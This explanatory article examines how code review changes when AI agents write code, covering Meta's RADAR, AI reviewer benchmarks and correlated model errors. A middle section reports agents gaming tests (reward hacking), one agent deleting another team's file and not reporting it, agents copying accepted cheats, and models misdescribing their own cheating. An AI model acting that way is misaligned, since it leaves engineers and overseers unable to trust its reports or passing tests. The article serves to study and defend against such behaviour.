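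The survey also asked what people do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time. In that case, 19.4% would block approval of a human-written change, and 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written one. For human code, the most common answer to what counts as enough evidence was tests that cover the risky behavior (41.0%). For AI code, it was the reviewer's own reasoning through all the critical cases (55.2%, compared with 28.5% for human code).

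That standard is hard to meet when reviewers are short of time. When an AI had written the change, respondents ranked running the code themselves, checking its tests and reading the surrounding code higher among their uses of time. These checks are slow, so a reviewer with three times as much to read as last year may be unable to apply the higher standard even if they believe in it.

What reviewers say also differs from what they do. In the eye-tracking experiment, 20 of the 32 participants said they used the same criteria for labeled and unlabeled code, but the group as a whole looked longer at the labeled parts. Rahman and colleagues' survey found strong distrust of AI authorship, but Singh and colleagues found no supported effect of an AI label on actual decisions. This may be because the survey asked about whole pull requests, with their history and context, while the experiment tested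 a single suggested revision. It may also be because people like to describe themselves as careful.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. As Rahman and colleagues summarize them, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers accepted changes labeled as machine-made slightly less often, though the supposed author was an automated repair tool and the participants were 37 students. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that 28 students checked code harder in some ways, and performed better in some respects, when told that a language model had written it. Perry and colleagues (2023) come closest to showing automation bias. Their participants wrote less secure code with an AI assistant than without one, and were more confident that it was secure. But they were writing code with an early assistant, not reviewing someone else's.

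How finished the code looks may be a greater danger than how it is labelled. In an online experiment, Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a programming puzzle, with or without explanatory comments. They then measured how closely each person's submission resembled the AI's code. The comments significantly influenced how much of the AI's code people adopted, regardless of their expertise. An agent can add as many comments as anyone wants without making the code any more correct.

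During the Bun rewrite, Claude began writing suspiciously long comments explaining why workarounds were acceptable. Sumner told the AI reviewers to treat a paragraph-long justification as a sign that the code was wrong, and Claude stopped writing them within a few hours.

Some of the distrust in the survey is about ownership rather than faults. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing AI-written changes for 29.3% of respondents and human-written changes for 14.6%. When judging AI-written changes, 57.5% consider the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32.3% consider the reputation of the AI tool. In part, they want someone who can explain the change and will still be available if it breaks.

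### Losing the skill to review

Agarwal and colleagues' map of opinions includes the worry that teams that skim their reviews now will have less skilled reviewers later. Rahman and colleagues describe something similar as "understanding and ownership debt", meaning that a team merges code nobody really understands and then has trouble maintaining it later. Both groups treat this as a possibility, and neither measured whether reviewers get worse.

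Reviewers' skill could plausibly decline as they write less code themselves, but that probably depends on how a team uses the agents. To preserve his team's knowledge, Sumner had Claude produce Rust that mirrored the old Zig file by file, and he says that anyone who understood the old code can understand the new. A team that lets agents design a system from scratch has no existing knowledge to carry over. To find out whether skill declines, researchers would have to test the same reviewers every year on code with planted faults, and compare those who still write code with those who mostly supervise agents.

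### Can better review habits fix this?

These results may partly reflect poor reviewing practice. Reviewers can do better when changes are small, when they work from a checklist, and when authors explain their changes. These practices help most with finding faults and much less with the amount of reading.

The Cisco data support keeping changes small, and smaller changes may also help with the problem Singh and colleagues found, to the extent that they are simpler. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 57.7% of respondents said size affects their initial trust in an AI-written change, against 45.0% for a human-written one. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code to review. Split into 400-line pieces, the new Bun would be 1,950 pull requests, each needing an hour. Some faults also arise only when the pieces are combined. For example, one change might let customers stay logged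 in on a shared computer, and another, a week later, might let logged-in customers see their full card details. Each might look fine to a reviewer who hasn't seen the other.

Small changes relieve the shortage if the team also limits how many it accepts, as the maintainers of OCaml and the Julia package in effect did.

Older studies of formal inspection found that checklists helped too. In one security experiment, a significant number of developers who had missed a well-known vulnerability found it once the researchers warned them it was there. A checklist gives reviewers that kind of warning every time, but only about faults that somebody has already thought of. After the regression in Bun, a sensible new item would be to check whether any assertion contains a step the program needs, but an automatic tool could check that on every line. The better a checklist item is, the stronger the case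 for automating it and leaving people to look for the problems that nobody has managed to write down.

AI changes what an author's notes on their code mean. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change before review, and reviewers found almost no defects in those changes. AgileConnection gives two opposite interpretations. Explaining the code may have led authors to find their own mistakes first, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author said, without asking whether it should. Smart Bear's staff read a sample of these reviews and decided in favor of the first interpretation, because reviewers were arguing with the notes and thinking about effects elsewhere in the program.

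That was a human author rethinking the work. An agent can also revise its code while explaining it, but it can explain incorrect code just as fluently as correct code. Reviewers seem to know this. In the survey, 70.9% said they ask for clarification when checking difficult logic in a human-written change, but only 50.0% ask the person behind an AI-written one. "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code", one respondent wrote. Sumner went further and withheld the author's reasoning from the AI reviewers so that it couldn't sway them.

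A note by the person who gave the instructions may be more useful. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, some as background and some as a requirement to check the code against. The prompt at least records what somebody wanted, and it's usually much shorter than the code. Long jobs have no single prompt, but a written guide can serve a similar purpose. Before the Bun rewrite began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should translate into Rust, and had Claude write the guide. Sumner read it, although nobody could have read a million lines of code in 11 days.

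## What happens when AI reviews code that AI wrote?

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. In it, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

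Much depends on what happens after the AI review. At Anthropic, the AI reviewer leaves comments and a person decides whether to approve the change. At Meta, an AI reviewer's approval can help a change enter the shared code without any human having read it.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that feeds it code and processes its answers. The simplest reviewers receive only the changed lines and a short description. Others also receive the complete files, or material from the rest of the project. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a set of 350 pull requests for testing AI reviewers, provides each request with all three amounts of material so that researchers can measure whether the extra material helps.

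In the online shop's discount fix, for example, the changed lines might compare two discount codes letter by letter. Whether "spring10" then matches "SPRING10" depends on whether the shop converts codes to capitals first. A reviewer that has only the changed lines has to guess, because that conversion would happen in another file. In *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, an evaluation published by CodeRabbit, Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026) likewise note that a change can look correct by itself and still break something elsewhere.

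A model can search for faults in response to a single request, or over several rounds in which it criticizes and revises its own review. Several agents can also search at once.

Language models readily produce plausible complaints about code that is fine, so many systems add a step that tries to confirm each suspected bug, discards the ones it can't confirm and ranks the rest by severity. Strict filtering discards real bugs, while loose filtering leaves so many comments that engineers stop reading them. *CR-Bench* (2026) calls this a fundamental trade-off.

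How readily an AI reviewer should flag code depends on whether it only advises or can merge changes itself. A false alarm from an adviser takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time. If the reviewer can merge changes, a false alarm only sends the change to a human reviewer, but a missed fault goes into the product. Such a reviewer should therefore reject a change whenever there's doubt, even if this causes many false alarms.

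### Meta's RADAR

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is built this way. Adams and colleagues describe a series of filters, each of which can send a change to a human reviewer. RADAR handles changes from AI and other automated sources as follows.

1. **Source.** RADAR identifies what produced the change. Some changes come from a fixed rule, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. Engineers approve the rule once, and no AI reads the individual changes. Changes that a language model wrote need individual checks. Many come from RACER, a Meta agent that does routine jobs such as deleting unused code, following prewritten instructions called runbooks.
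2. **Track record.** Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few of its changes reverted or rejected by people, and landed enough changes for that record to mean something.
3. **Fixed exclusions.** RADAR doesn't merge changes to open-source code, to code that needs extra reviewers, or to code subject to US financial-reporting controls. It also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents, and those with words such as "test" in their names, so that people keep watch over the testing system itself.
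4. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. In some parts of Meta, runbooks with a strong record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%. Other AI sources need a place in the safest 20%.
5. **Language-model review.** An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe categories (formatting, logging, added tests) or signs of risk (logic errors, security holes, high complexity). It approves only if it finds no sign of risk and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
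6. **Deterministic checks.** Automatic checks that give the same answer every time, such as tests, must also pass.
7. **Delay.** An approved change waits for a set time before it lands, and a person can still reject it.
8. **Volume caps.** Each runbook has a daily limit, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for those with a long safe record.

The 8 out of 10 is a cutoff on a score, not an 80% chance that the change is safe. Adams and colleagues don't report how often a change that scored 8 turned out to be faulty.

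The default risk cutoff is much stricter for changes written by people, allowing only the safest 5%, presumably because a person's change could be about anything while a runbook does one narrow job. A change that passes can land immediately and get its human review afterwards. RADAR then applies tighter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

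These authors must also belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding when a service breaks. That requirement makes somebody who knows the system responsible for fixing it, though it doesn't find bugs. The exclusion of financial-reporting code also has more to do with who must approve a change than with how likely the change is to be wrong.

### Why RADAR's safety record doesn't settle the matter

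By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

RADAR selects changes that are already unlikely to cause incidents, and Meta didn't assign changes to AI or human review at random, so it doesn't follow that AI reviewers are 50 times better than human ones.

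Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 out of 100,000 changes each caused an incident, the score would flag 10,000 changes, including 60 of those 100.

| | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 6.0 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.44 |

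The unflagged changes have less than a thirteenth of the incident rate of the flagged ones, even though no AI reviewer has read either group. RADAR's cutoffs are much stricter, which should widen the gap, but the paper compares RADAR's changes with all others, not just with the riskiest tenth. RADAR also excludes runbooks with a recent incident, and many of its changes, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, rarely bring down a service even when they are reviewed badly.

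The difference between the two results also suggests that selection explains much of RADAR's advantage. That advantage is very large for production incidents, which the risk score is mainly designed to predict, but only threefold for reverts.

The rates also count all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it didn't merge. If none of those landed, they couldn't have caused an incident, and counting them would make the rate look too low. But that would only change the result by a factor of about 1.6, so it can't explain a fiftyfold difference.

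The closest evidence to a comparison with human reviewers is in a footnote. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the sentence reporting this is slightly garbled. However, the experts were judging in hindsight and already knew that RADAR had let the changes through.

Meta also relaxed its risk cutoff from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say that safety held up. But they give the same overall rates for this as for the whole rollout, without separate figures for before and after, so readers can't tell what effect the new cutoff had. One organization within Meta goes further and in effect skips the score for automated changes, relying on the language model instead. Separate results for that organization would be much better evidence of how well the AI reviewer works.

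A fair test would take changes that qualify for RADAR and randomly send half of them to human reviewers. Incidents among these changes are rare, so the test would need a very large number of changes, but RADAR reviews up to 25,000 a day.

The record still shows that a large company can identify hundreds of thousands of changes that it can accept with little or no human reading and few incidents. That frees reviewers for the remaining changes, but there are many of them. Only about 26% of changes passed the verification step that RADAR applies to human-written code.

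The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". Time can't fall by more than 100%, so this must be a ratio. RADAR cut the time by about 70% if human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, or by about 77% if they took 330% longer (4.3 times as long). The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Some of this speed also comes from selection, since simple changes close sooner whoever reviews them.

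### Reviewers that only advise

Anthropic announced its Code Review product in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* on March 9, 2026. When somebody opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to confirm what they find, and rank the results. Large changes get more agents, and an average review takes about 20 minutes. The engineer gets one summary plus comments on particular lines, but the product can't approve the pull request.

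After Anthropic began using Code Review internally, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Code Review found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. In one case it flagged a single-line change that would have stopped people from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem.

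Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The actual false-alarm rate may be higher, because an engineer in a hurry may ignore a bad comment without marking it. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The company's study of past incidents on claude.ai is better evidence on that.

InfoQ (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nir Zabari, who complained that the announcement didn't explain what each agent looks for or why the system is better than its rivals. Another user objected that Claude was reviewing code that Claude had written, and said this didn't meet even a minimum safety standard. The objection has some merit, since copies of one model may well overlook the same things. But the login bug shows that such a reviewer can still find faults that an engineer would miss.

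Cost limits how widely anyone can use this kind of review. Anthropic says a review costs $15 to $25 on average. At $20 each, reviewing the 110 million pull requests that agents drafted on GitHub in September would have cost $2.2 billion. Most changes will therefore get a cheaper review, or a system like RADAR will have to select which ones get the expensive one.

*Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since released a beta of Claude Ship, another set of agents that review pull requests. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes GitHub's new "Max" tier, in which eight AI reviewers examine a change and the system combines their findings into one review. With a budget of $3, the share of critical bugs that GitHub's reviewers caught rose from 61.3% to 66.2% when GitHub mixed different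 models, which still left about a third undetected, according to *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026).

### Tests with known bugs

Companies that sell AI reviewers have an interest in good results. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), who work at the cloud software company Nutanix, ran a more independent test in *CR-Bench-v2*. They took real bugs from open-source Python projects, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and gave that pull request to AI reviewers to see whether they would notice the bug. The main test used 174 bugs, 63 of them from the web framework Django.

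| AI reviewer | Known bugs found | Severe bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | 33.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, revising its own review | 33.0% | 45.8% |
| Gemini Code Assist (commercial product) | 8.1% | not given |

The best AI reviewers found just over a quarter of the medium-severity bugs. They did better on severe bugs but still missed more than half. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help human reviewers and shouldn't decide what gets merged.

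The judges in the study rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, yet it missed nearly 92% of the known bugs. A team that chooses a reviewer by how much engineers like it could be happy for months with one that misses most bugs. Anthropic's figure of under 1% calls for the same caution, because it measures whether engineers objected to the comments they got.

The other 22% of the Google product's comments neither identified the known bug nor made another valid suggestion, so they are closer to what people mean by false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini found as many bugs as its GPT-5.2, but the useful share of its comments was 17 percentage points lower. An engineer using GPT-5-mini would have to read more bad comments to find the same number of bugs.

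Having a model criticize and revise its own review improved both measures for every model tested. For GPT-5.2, the gain in bugs found was only 3 to 6 points, depending on the judge, and could have been due to chance. Still, the trade-off between missed bugs and noise is evidently not fixed, because a better search can reduce both.

The figure of "a third" estimates what an AI reviewer would have caught beyond the existing review. It shouldn't be compared with the share of bugs human reviewers catch, because all of these bugs had already passed whatever review the project had at the time, so people's score on them is close to zero by construction. Anthropic's study of past incidents has the same structure and also found about a third, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

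Some features of the test probably raise the AI reviewers' scores. The researchers used a language model to discard bugs that couldn't be inferred from the code, and the bugs and their fixes are public, so the models' training data may include them. On the other hand, GPT-5.2 is well behind the best models now available, although CodeRabbit's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra found that it caught only about 4% more labeled bugs. GitHub's higher figures come from a different test, and the choice of bugs makes a large difference. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's public benchmark as using representative pull requests and several sources for what counts as a real problem. Bugs that once slipped past a project's reviewers are likely to be harder to spot than a representative selection.

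The benchmark also raises the question of who checks the checkers. Pereira and colleagues used three AI models to judge whether each comment identified the bug. To check these judges, they had three expert developers label 60 of the comments. One AI judge agreed with the experts' majority on 71.7% of them, but agreement between pairs of experts ranged from only 48% to 75%. The three AI judges ranked the reviewers broadly similarly but gave them different scores, so the comparisons between reviewers are more trustworthy than any single score.

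These tests leave out the human who reads the AI's comments. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research which found that people with AI assistance reported more minor issues but no more severe ones. One possible reason is that a list of small problems distracts reviewers from looking for a large one. If so, an AI reviewer that finds severe bugs on its own might still add little in practice unless it lists them first, as Anthropic's ranking step tries to do.

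### Why an agent's own passing tests are weak evidence

Many coding agents test their work before they submit it, and a reviewer who is short of time may take passing tests as proof that the code works. But an agent that misunderstands a request can repeat the mistake in both the code and the test, so the test passes anyway, as in the discount fix. An agent can also cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, as StrongDM's "return true" function did.

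How often this happens varies widely by model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

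The scenarios cover more than software tests. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Each variant ran only five times, so the estimates are rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is also 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

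Some simple arithmetic shows what cheating does to the value of a passed test. Suppose an agent cheats on a share *c* of its tasks and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass with probability *p*. The share of passing results that are cheats is then

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*).

The table applies this to three of Gray Swan's rates, for an easy task that 90% of honest attempts pass and a hard one that 30% pass.

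| Cheating rate | Cheats among passes, easy task | Cheats among passes, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 53.5% | 77.6% |

Difficult tasks make the problem worse because fewer honest attempts pass, so cheats make up a larger share of the passes. The rates at any given company could be much lower or higher, depending on how easy it is to cheat and how hard the work is. But a team would be unwise to trust passed tests from all three models equally. Even an honest pass shows only that the code satisfies the tests.

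Tests are stronger evidence when the agent didn't write them and can't change them, like the test suite that existed before the Bun rewrite. RADAR takes a partial precaution by blocking runbooks with "test" in their names, but its AI reviewer counts an added test as a sign of safety. An added test is unlikely to break a running service, but a bad one can make a later faulty change look correct.

An AI reviewer can catch a cheat without stopping it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions in a shared record. When their instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat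 accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

The effect carried over to new work. When agents were given a different problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the earlier record cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was empty. At a company where many agents share a code base, old pull requests, including rejected ones, are a similar record. These results suggest removing rejected cheats from what other agents can read, as well as refusing to merge them.

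Asking the agent whether it cheated is also an unreliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined cheated in cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The AI Security Institute used another language model to search the agents' records for cheating, so it also had to find out how well this monitor worked. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed, and they treat the rates of cheating it found as lower bounds. A software company can test its AI reviewer in the same way, using bugs from its own past incidents, and repeat the test whenever it changes the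 model.

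## How much does each added reviewer help?

If one AI reviewer misses a third of the faults, a team can add more reviewers. How much this helps depends on how often the reviewers miss the same faults.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each reviewer misses a fault with probability *q*, and the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't make another's more or less likely. Then *n* reviewers all miss the fault with probability *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 30%, two reviewers miss 9% of faults and five miss about 0.2%. The question of who reviews the reviewers would then hardly matter, because a team could reduce misses to any level it wanted by adding a few more reviewers.

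But some faults get past every reviewer of the same kind. Suppose the online shop's sales team decided last year that discount codes don't apply to gift cards, and nobody wrote this down. A model that reads the code can't notice that a change breaks the rule, and neither can ten copies of the model. If such shared misses make up a share *h* of all faults, the share that gets past *n* reviewers is

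*h* + (1 − *h*) × *q*ⁿ.

| Reviewers | Missed if all misses are independent | Missed if 5% of faults are shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Adding reviewers of the same kind shrinks only the second part of the formula, so the total never gets below *h*. A different kind of check can lower *h* itself, because *h* depends on who or what is checking. For example, someone from the sales team might spot the gift card fault in a minute.

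The 5% is only an illustration. A *q* of 30% is about right for the best reviewer tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which caught 71.9% of known bugs. It's much too low for the reviewers tested by Pereira and colleagues, the best of which missed about two thirds.

### When to stop

A team should stop adding reviewers when the next one's expected saving falls below its price. If a change carries an expected loss *L* before any review, reviewer number *n* saves

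*L* × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *q*) × *q*ⁿ⁻¹.

If a change has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $10,000, the expected loss is $1,000. With the same *h* and *q* as before, the first four reviewers save about $665, $200, $60 and $18 respectively. At $20 a review, the middle of the range Anthropic gives for its own product, the team should stop after three.

About $76 of expected loss then remains, $50 of it from shared misses. A different kind of check that caught only 40% of the remaining faults, including the shared ones, would save about $30, so it would be worth paying $20 for. A fourth copy of the existing reviewer would not be worth $20, even though that reviewer is much better than the new check.

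Under the rule, worse reviewers justify more reviews. If each reviewer missed two thirds of the faults outside the shared group, the seventh would still save about $28. That holds only if their misses on those faults are independent.

The price should also include the time people spend on false alarms. An engineer who costs $120 an hour and takes 10 minutes to dismiss one adds $20, as much as the review itself. False alarms also make up a larger share of the objections later in the chain, because earlier reviewers have already removed many of the real faults. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculates how this share changes with the fault rate for AI reviewers of short functions. About 12% of rejections are false alarms when 30% of the functions are faulty, and about 35% are when 10% are faulty. With a different set of labels for which functions were correct,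 the figures are 27% and 59%.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers relied on independence long before AI reviewers existed. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that separate programmers would make different mistakes. Airbus used a two-program variant in the A310's wing-flap controls, where the system disconnected if the programs disagreed.

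In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

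Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it's zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the errors, since an earlier project had exposed its ambiguities. The shared faults they had analyzed also appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem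 are harder, so different people get them wrong.

The Knight and Leveson experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a later partial replication by Hatton on a different problem also didn't find that versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may still help, but by less than multiplying the failure rates suggests.

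Proving that two highly reliable checks are independent would also be very hard. If each misses one fault in 10,000, independence implies that both miss the same fault one time in 100 million, and a team would need hundreds of millions of cases to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

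### Language models share mistakes too

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, pairs did so about 60% of the time on questions with three wrong options, compared with a third by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

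These figures measure whether two wrong models give the same wrong answer. For a chain of reviewers, what matters is whether they go wrong on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure called CAPA that takes account of both. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes them look more alike than they are. CAPA therefore uses the formula

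(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means the two models are no more alike than chance, and 1 means they are identical. In the simplest version, they score 0.5 if they agree on 91% of questions. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option.

In a study of 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, after adjusting for those models' accuracy. An AI reviewer from another vendor may therefore still be lenient about mistakes it would have made itself. The models are at least two years old, and the study doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

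Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. For *k* judges with an average correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ).

Nine judges were therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that above about 2.6.

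In code review, one justified objection can stop a bad change, so the share of items that every reviewer gets wrong matters more than the number of votes. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, or about 1.3%. Neither figure estimates *h* for code.

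### Reading the same code forty times

Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) comes closer to measuring *h* for code. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions. Dong collected 110 that passed the tests given to the model but failed a larger hidden set, and 150 that passed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then read each function eight times without access to the hidden tests.

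One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions, and eight together caught 30.0%. If the readings had been independent, eight would have caught about 60%. The eight readings also flagged 16% of the correct functions. These catch rates are low partly because functions with easier faults had already failed the visible tests.

We can use these results to test the formula for shared misses. To match the results after one reading and after eight, *h* must be about 69% and *q* about 66%. With those values, the formula predicts that the eighth reading adds about 0.6 percentage points, but it added 1.9. So faults vary in difficulty, rather than dividing neatly into those that every reading misses and those that any reading might catch, and more readings keep finding a few of the harder ones. In practice, *h* is more a level at which progress becomes very slow and expensive than a hard floor.

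After 40 readings by six reviewer setups, none had flagged 32 of the 110 faulty functions (29%). Two AI raters later judged that the written instructions for 25 of these didn't determine the right answer. If the raters were right, another reading of the code would probably help less than asking whoever requested the function what it should do.

### Which differences help most?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI reviewers can replace human ones if several independent agents, perhaps with different models and instructions, must all approve a change before it is accepted. It concedes that a model family may overlook the kind of security hole it tends to write, and recommends adding specialized security models to catch these. How well this approach works depends on how much each difference between reviewers reduces the number of flaws they all miss.

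**Different vendors.** In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh copy of Claude found 56 of them. A second Claude review found eight more, while a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 added 29 to the original 56. The first Claude review and the GPT-5.4 review both missed the other 65.

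Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, which weakens the case for a second vendor. Of the 145 errors for which Song could compare them, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped mostly because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. The scoring program may also have undercounted what Claude found, because it looked for Korean keywords and most of the first Claude reviews were in English.

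Yang and colleagues compared several ways of increasing review effort. They tested agents on 1,000 open-source pull requests with known bugs, and counted a bug as found if it was among an agent's top five comments. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over bugs that people found before the merge and bugs that people found after it.

| Setup | Bugs found | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
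| One reviewer | 57% | $1.77 |
| Three copies | 61% | $6.31 |
| Five copies | 62% | $9.77 |
| Three different models | 60% | $6.24 |
| One reviewer, told to be more comprehensive | 63% | $1.59 |

Three independent reviewers who each found 57% would together find about 92%. The three copies found 61%, and using different models was no better. Part of the shortfall may come from the agent that merged the reviews into one list, since it could discard correct findings. But an engineer would read the merged list, so 61% is still the share they would see.

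Some of this extra review is still worthwhile under the cost rule. Two more copies find another 3.5% of bugs for about $4.55, which is worth paying if the expected loss from a change is above $130. The next two copies are worth paying for only if that loss is above about $290. These thresholds don't include the time engineers spend reading the comments.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on hardware designs, also recommends combining different models rather than asking one model repeatedly. It suggests settling disagreements by simulating the circuit, which gives the reviewers evidence they can't get by reading.

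Changing the prompt gave the best result in the table and cost slightly less than the ordinary review. But the gain almost disappeared with the newer Claude Opus 5, which already reported more by default.

Dong added a sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. In a single reading, the number of faulty functions it flagged rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. It probably flagged more correct functions too. Extra objections are useful only if they lead to better code, and when the author model revised its code in response, the share that passed the hidden tests did not clearly increase.

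In Yang and colleagues' test, human reviewers had caught half the bugs before the merge and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those they had missed, so bugs that people miss tend to be harder for AI too, though it still found most of them. Together, people and the AI found 82.1% of the bugs, fairly close to the 86% expected if their misses were independent.

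The human reviewers' score of 50% only reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, but the differences between kinds of bug are informative. People did much better than the AI on problems that would make the code hard to maintain, while the AI did better on severe bugs and those affecting reliability. The AI agents did worse on two large private code bases, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project.

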